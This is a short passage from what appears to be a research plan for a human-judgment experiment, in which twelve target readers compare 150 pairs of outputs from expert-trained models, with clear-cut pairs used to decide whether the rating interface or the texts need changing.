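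The first experiment with people should have target readers judge the existing outputs of the expert-trained models, with clear-cut pairs and repeats mixed in. Twelve readers judging 150 pairs of outputs would need about 30 hours of reading in total, plus 20 minutes each for the clear-cut pairs. If most readers choose the easier text in the clear-cut pairs, the buttons are probably not the problem, and researchers should try texts that differ more before they redesign the screen. If many readers don't, researchers should run the two-interface experiment next and finish it before collecting thousands of new training labels.
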